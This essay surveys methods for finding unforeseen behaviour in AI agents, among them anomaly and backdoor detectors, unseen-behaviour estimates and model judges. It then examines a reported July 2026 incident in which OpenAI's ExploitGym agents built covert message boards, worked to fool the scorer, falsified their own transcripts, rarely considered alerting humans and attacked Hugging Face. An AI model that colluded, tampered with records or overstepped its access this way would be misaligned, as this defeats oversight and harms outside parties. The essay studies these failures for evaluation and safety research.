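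A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But the agent was told that each model had something hidden in it and had ten guesses at what it was, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditors different resources, such as transcripts of the model on a related benchmark, and found that this background material can also matter.

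### Sorting transcripts without labels

Evaluators can also search the transcripts they already have. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agents and picks out behaviours that are more common in one group than in another, without a list of misbehaviours. A person then decides whether the difference matters. This could reveal that one version of the meeting-room agent makes far more provisional bookings than the previous one. The comparison would miss this behaviour if every version did it equally often.

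Another option is to sort transcripts into clusters and look at the small or unfamiliar ones. A language model can generate the categories, but *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that these change with the order of the transcripts. Standard clustering algorithms are more stable but don't label what the transcripts in a cluster have in common, so the paper combines the two methods.

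Researchers can compute distance scores for very large collections. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They measured each item's average distance to the five most similar items by other agents in the same week, counting at most one per agent. They caution that embedding distance also reflects topic, genre and length, so an agent with a high score may have done something unprecedented or may only have written a long post on an unusual topic.

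### Estimating what is still unseen

However long a search goes on, evaluators will want to know how much it has missed. Suppose they sort 10,000 transcripts by type of behaviour, and 40 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate for the next transcript is

chance of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of transcripts = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

This works because a transcript's type is missing from the other 9,999 only if the transcript is one of the 40 whose type appears once. So if each transcript in turn had been the last to arrive, 40 of the 10,000 would have shown a new type.

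If the agent then does a million more jobs under the same conditions, about 4,000 of the transcripts should show types that are missing from the archive. We can't tell from this estimate whether those transcripts belong to a few dozen types or thousands, or whether any are dangerous. The estimate also depends on how narrowly we define a type. It is close to 100% if a type is an exact sequence of words, because almost every transcript is then the only one of its type, and close to zero if a type is as broad as "did something with a calendar".

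The formula assumes that the 10,000 transcripts and the next one are random draws from the same source. A directed search breaks this assumption because it chooses situations likely to produce something new. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, about 27% of GPT-4o's proposals entered the archive, compared with 57% of Claude's. Both models were testing GPT-4o, so the difference comes from the searchers and does not measure how often GPT-4o's users would see something new.

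*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) goes further and changes how the tested model chooses its words. To bring out behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch, it mixes the model's ordinary next-word probabilities with its probabilities under a prompt that encourages the behaviour. This is an efficient way to see what a rare behaviour looks like, but its frequency in the altered conversations would not show how often it appears in ordinary ones.

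The estimate can also fail when the environment changes. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed unsanctioned behaviour in none of 1,319 runs in one test environment and in 1,326 of 2,498 runs (53%) in another, though some cases may have been confusion about the task. The first result alone gave no reason to expect the second. Evaluators who want both discoveries and an estimate therefore need two collections, one from a directed search and one drawn at random from ordinary use. They also need a new random sample whenever the agent's job or tools change.

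### Signs inside the network

A model's transcripts can look ordinary even when something unusual is happening inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to monitor internal activity. Some look for a known sign, such as malicious intent. Others record normal activity and flag whatever differs from it, so nobody has to specify the danger in advance.

Group-based subset scanning is a method of the second kind, which Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, used to detect creative images. They began by recording how active each artificial neuron was while an image generator made 250 ordinary pictures. For each neuron and each new picture, they then calculated a p-value in the same way as Cooper and colleagues' memorisation test, with the neuron's activity as the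 score and the 250 ordinary pictures as the controls. A low p-value means unusually high activity. One low value proves little, since 5% of values will fall below about 0.05 by chance. The method therefore looks for a group of pictures and a group of neurons that have too many low values between them. If a share q of N values falls below a threshold α, the score is

N × [q × ln(q/α) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))]

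With 100 values and a threshold of 0.05, about five should fall below the threshold. If exactly five do, the score is 0, and if 20 do, it is about 14. The search holds the neurons fixed while it finds the highest-scoring group of pictures, then holds those pictures fixed while it finds the highest-scoring group of neurons, and repeats both steps.

Cintas and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen unusual case above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When a tenth of the pictures in a batch were creative, the method scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three sets of simple images. With one picture at a time, it scored only 0.53 to 0.63. The test also favoured the method because the generator made its creative pictures by switching on neurons that are usually quiet, and the detector looks for unusually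 active neurons. Nobody has shown that an agent's new strategies produce such clear differences in neuron activity.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to check whether a model produced an output for an unusual reason. The meeting-room agent might book a room because somebody asked for one or to keep a spare, and the two bookings could look identical. A detector would learn the agent's usual internal activity during bookings that people trust, and flag a booking whose activity is different.

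Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that answer correctly when a prompt contains certain names and use a faulty rule when it contains others. The detectors were trained on easy questions with the first set of names, then had to detect the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. On most arithmetic tasks, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On five other tasks, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.42 and 0.53, which is close to guessing. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of these tasks, which left little to detect, but it had on the other two. No detector worked well on every model and task.

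In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report much better results with a method related to influence functions. They change the model's weights slightly in many random ways and record how each change affects the output in question and a set of trusted examples. If the same changes make both better or worse, the output probably came from the same mechanism as the trusted examples. If the effects seem unrelated, the detector flags the output.

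They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden responses that someone has trained into a model and that appear only with a trigger. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of backdoor detection, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, even when the model's internal activity was disguised in a way that defeated other detectors.

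Results may be weaker on behaviour that nobody planted. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weights that barely affect normal behaviour, because ordinary tests would otherwise expose it. This makes sense for a backdoor. But an agent that makes phantom bookings may use the same skills as it does for real ones, and a detector could then classify the phantom bookings as normal.

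### Nine true alarms and ten thousand false ones

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a million transcripts include ten dangerous new cases, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous new cases | 9 | 1 |
| All other transcripts | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

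Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If checking a transcript takes five minutes, checking all the alarms takes more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only nine of the other 999,990 transcripts, a rate of about 0.0009%. An AUROC of 0.98 doesn't show whether that is possible, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and only the strictest would work here. Measuring such a low rate would take well over 100,000 ordinary transcripts. Subset scanning would also be much harder than in the image experiments, because dangerous cases make up 0.001% of this collection rather than 10%.

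A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first detector's, would leave about 100 false alarms and eight real ones, which one person could read in a day or so. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, all 10,000 false alarms will get through, and both checks will miss the same dangerous case. Sorting the alarms by severity also helps, since an alarm about an agent's unusual file names can wait.

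### Blind spots in the judge

A model that judges a similar model's work is likely to share its mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o invented the tasks, attempted them and scored the answers that had no simple check. One task was to work out the shape of an object from three views. The front view showed a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, but the side view was only 5 units high, so no object could fit both. GPT-4o confidently described a square pyramid, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

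A judge's summary can also hide a behaviour before it is scored. If the judge summarises the phantom bookings as "reserved rooms for provisional meetings", the archive will already contain thousands of similar entries, and the behaviour will score low on both novelty and severity. A judge trained on the same text about offices as the agent may well produce that summary.

Gupta and colleagues found that the result can depend substantially on which model conducts the test. One planted habit raised the average score by only about 1 point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about 6 when other models did. They also compared scores from model judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, partly because the researchers had refined their instructions by studying its mistakes.

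Using several models is a sensible precaution because it should catch errors peculiar to one company's models, though probably not assumptions they all learned from the same internet text. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors worked through 181 seeds with each model, and three judges from different companies scored all 362 transcripts.

A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. More realistic scenarios produced a median 47% reduction in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The researchers had also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models then failed to notice them, so a model can score well just by missing them. Anthropic later added an option to run tests with the instructions and software that a model has in real use.

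Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, draw a warning from animal research, where scientists have often concluded that an animal lacked an ability when the test was poor. People should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge did not flag. They are very unlikely to find the one dangerous case among 990,000, but they may notice a common behaviour that the judge has been labelling as normal.

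## The agents' message board at OpenAI, measured each way

The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 is a real case to try these methods on. OpenAI published its account on August 26. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two reports contain good evidence on some of the four meanings of "never trained to produce" and hardly any on others.

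### What the agents did together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On July 8, an agent whose task was impossible found it could leave text in the store where other agents would see it, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

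The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. They adopted words for pausing or vetoing a plan, set up personal mailboxes, and started signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt at the task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

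Most of this effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had not included. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything except the specified flaw, and the published ExploitGym paper led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts to check. As METR understands it, the agents could have got perfect scores simply by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some altered the records of their own actions to do this.

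From July 11 to July 13, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its internal systems. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR's explanation is more convincing because the agents already had the flags. The counts are less reliable because the motives overlapped, with 97 of the 100 agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts, and because METR's staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

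### What people had expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started:

| Subject | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had broken out separately, or one agent had started several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents communicated, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Messages | Reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled, or agents had occasionally seen each other's files | Several message boards, one with over 70,000 messages and files |
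| Goal | Stealing the answers | Mostly, learning how to fool the scorer |
| Altruism | Not stated | Agents risked their own tasks to help the others |
| Records | No sophisticated cover-up, since investigators had not seen one before | A large effort to alter transcripts |

Cotra investigates AI misbehaviour professionally, so her surprise is some evidence. It is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast, because she wrote the list afterwards and without probabilities. She also knew from the beginning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Her mistakes were about what kind of incident it was, and they don't show what probability she would have given in June to any such incident.

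METR had good reason to expect trouble of some sort. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that people had predicted the broad pattern long ago. The commenter had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their tasks. A prediction that broad deserves only a little credit, like Colin Fraser's prediction about emergent misalignment.

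Another commenter noticed parallels with "The Terrarium", a story on the same site in which agents put emotional pressure on others, especially those with little budget left, to sacrifice themselves. So someone had already imagined one of the details on Cotra's list. But stories don't come with probabilities, and nobody counts how many have not come true.

People at OpenAI had the most reason to expect the message board. Several researchers there told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May. For anyone who knew this, another board in July should have had low surprisal, although one with 1,200 members might still have had high surprisal.

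### What OpenAI had intended

OpenAI intended several of the behaviours involved in the attack, but not the attack itself. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, and to measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products. It did not intend agents with separate tasks to communicate with each other, or to combine these abilities and use them against the test and an outside company.

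Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents. METR reports that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one flaw, so they did not invite the attack. But the instructions may have supplied part of the motive. Agents read in them that other methods would fail, and so had more reason to study the scorer.

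### What training had rewarded

The July run was a test, so any reward that changed the model must have come earlier. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the shared store asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from millions of past training and test runs. It found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels even without the official collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the agents first generalised the habit from the official tool, because agents that use it benefit from working together. If this is right, training had rewarded small versions of what the agents did in July.

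OpenAI also measured how often agents communicated without authorisation during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 attempts contain unauthorised messages throughout training, while the number containing serious ones rises from 1 to 10. An evaluator who counts all unauthorised messages will see no change, even though serious cases have increased tenfold.

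The flat rate is some evidence against the idea that reward strengthened the habit in general, since that should have made it more common. Reward may have made agents better at using a channel without making them more likely to open one. Later agents may also have found more notes from earlier ones and so had more to share.

The agents did probe their surroundings without authorisation more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a test website display a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gained extra control over its computer, changed the time and earned the reward. This resembles the shortcuts that Li and colleagues found in engineering tasks, except that here the reward made similar behaviour more likely.

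So training had rewarded improvised messages and probing, but neither OpenAI nor METR describes a training run that rewarded hundreds of agents for attacking another company.

### An explanation without the retraining

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading old transcripts in hindsight. OpenAI does not report running the with-and-without test, which would mean retraining the model without the rewarded episodes. The review is good evidence that similar behaviour occurred and earned reward before July, but it cannot show that the model would have behaved differently in July if it had never earned that reward.

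OpenAI's switch to a fresh copy of the store on July 6 came close to being an experiment, because OpenAI says it erased all the messages on the old board. By the end of July 8, agents had built at least two new boards. The agent that started the main one did not know about the other, which was about five hours older. These agents are therefore unlikely to have got the idea from old notes. It probably came from either the model's training or the situation, in which agents with impossible tasks shared a place to write.

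The erasure cannot separate those two explanations. The May 12 note was the first request of its kind in that store, and its writer had no earlier board there to copy, which suggests that the situation may have been enough. But that agent's model had already had some training and may have learned elsewhere to use improvised channels.

OpenAI could separate the effects of the two kinds of training by training four versions of the model: one as before, one without the rewarded episodes of improvised communication, one without the official collaboration tool, and one without either. It would give many copies of each version the same tasks and a fresh, properly isolated store. If boards appeared just as often without the rewarded episodes, those episodes were not necessary, even if OpenAI had read every transcript correctly. If boards disappeared only when both kinds of training were missing,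 either kind was enough to produce them.

METR had asked for evidence of this sort in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents, and that it recommended experiments that remove parts of the data. A less demanding first step would be to run saved earlier versions of the research model in the July conditions and see when boards begin to appear. OpenAI has shut the model down and moved the saved versions into restricted storage, so it would have to make an exception to allow this.

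Any of these experiments would need large groups of agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts a board. An evaluator who tests 100 agents one at a time has a 99% chance of seeing no boards. If 30,000 agents share a store, there is a 95% chance that at least one starts a board, and hundreds of others can then join it. The 3/n upper bound for a behaviour that never appears assumes independent runs, so it does not apply once agents can interact. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board also do not count as 1,200 independent discoveries, because most of them found a board that already existed.

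### An old plan in a new place

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data for the behaviour, but the data almost certainly includes the basic strategy. People have left notes for each other in shared places for about as long as they have been able to write, and some pupils cheat in exams the same way, by hiding answers in the school toilets.

The means were less familiar. In May, agents had left notes as ordinary files, but in July they wrote messages in folder names. METR traced one of the later inventions in detail. On July 9, an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, when the main list of messages had become too long, a second agent created a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. This one caught on, and a third agent deliberately copied it. The second mailbox was new to the agent that made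 it only in the sense that the idea had not come up earlier in its run, since mailboxes are common in pretraining text.

The verdict differs between three descriptions of the behaviour:

| Behaviour description | In the pretraining text? | Rewarded in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes for others in a shared place | Almost certainly | Yes, in rare cases, according to OpenAI |
| Turning a software store into a message board | Unknown | Agents did it in training from May, but OpenAI does not say which of those runs earned reward |
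| Hundreds of agents dividing up an attack to learn how a test is scored | The parts, very probably; the whole, probably not | No reported case |

Having many agents also made new things possible. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never find out what the scorer does next. Agents on the board arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone, but acknowledges that it is hard to know how difficult they were without further experiments.

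### Impossible tasks and long runs

Difficulty was a strong predictor of which tasks came up on the board. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they were allowed more reasoning. An agent that is stuck for days has more time to explore its surroundings than one that finishes in an hour.

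Task difficulty helps explain when agents looked for another way, but not why they chose this one. An agent with an impossible task could instead have given up or reported that the task was broken. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misbehaviour, and none of those agents did.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. If both figures are right and cover the same tasks, models must have obtained the flag in some of the impossible tasks by a forbidden route. A scorer that checks only the flag would count those tasks as solved.

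One LessWrong commenter wanted ExploitGym withdrawn immediately, because its agents are instructed to hack and many of them then have no legitimate way to succeed. This is a serious defect, which Singh and colleagues avoided in their tests of changed surroundings by keeping only tasks that a model could still solve. But ExploitGym cannot be the whole cause, since the agent that left the note on May 12 was looking for a protein database file and had not been told to hack anything.

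In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. That may be the best case, but even a much smaller effect would mean that any reported rate for this behaviour should come with a description of the setup.

### How much the investigators could see

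The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's account of the training.

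Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

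The final data had good coverage. METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts it had. For a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%. The transcripts OpenAI first supplied covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the difference affected the findings. METR learned about the falsified entries only on its last visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

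Several commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to the terms of access. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and that using a participating model as the analyst would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. Another refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and could decline to invite METR next time. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back, and that the result was much better than the company's own account alone. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

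An analyst that sympathises with the agents and a company that cares about its reputation would both tend to make the incident look milder. The finding that about 700 agents joined an attack is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding that they rarely tried to deceive humans needs more caution. METR warns, however, that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents organised themselves.

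### Seen in May

People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour long before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, heavy use by agents brought the store down. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it and spent the next two days making repairs. OpenAI says that the leaders handling incidents did not yet realise that the board existed or that communication between agents was significant. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were posting on a new board the next day.

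Forlini reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI lacked a good estimate of how severe the behaviour was. One agent using a message board to ask for a missing file is a minor curiosity, but the same board lets thousands of agents share anything they discover, including ways out of the test. A better novelty detector would probably not have helped, because message boards were a known behaviour after the sightings in May and June, and each new one would have scored low for novelty.

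OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Detection is easier once developers know what to look for, and OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms. Under its new rules, staff should pause an activity that raises an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, this rule would have stopped the run only if the people on call had thought a message board warranted an alarm.
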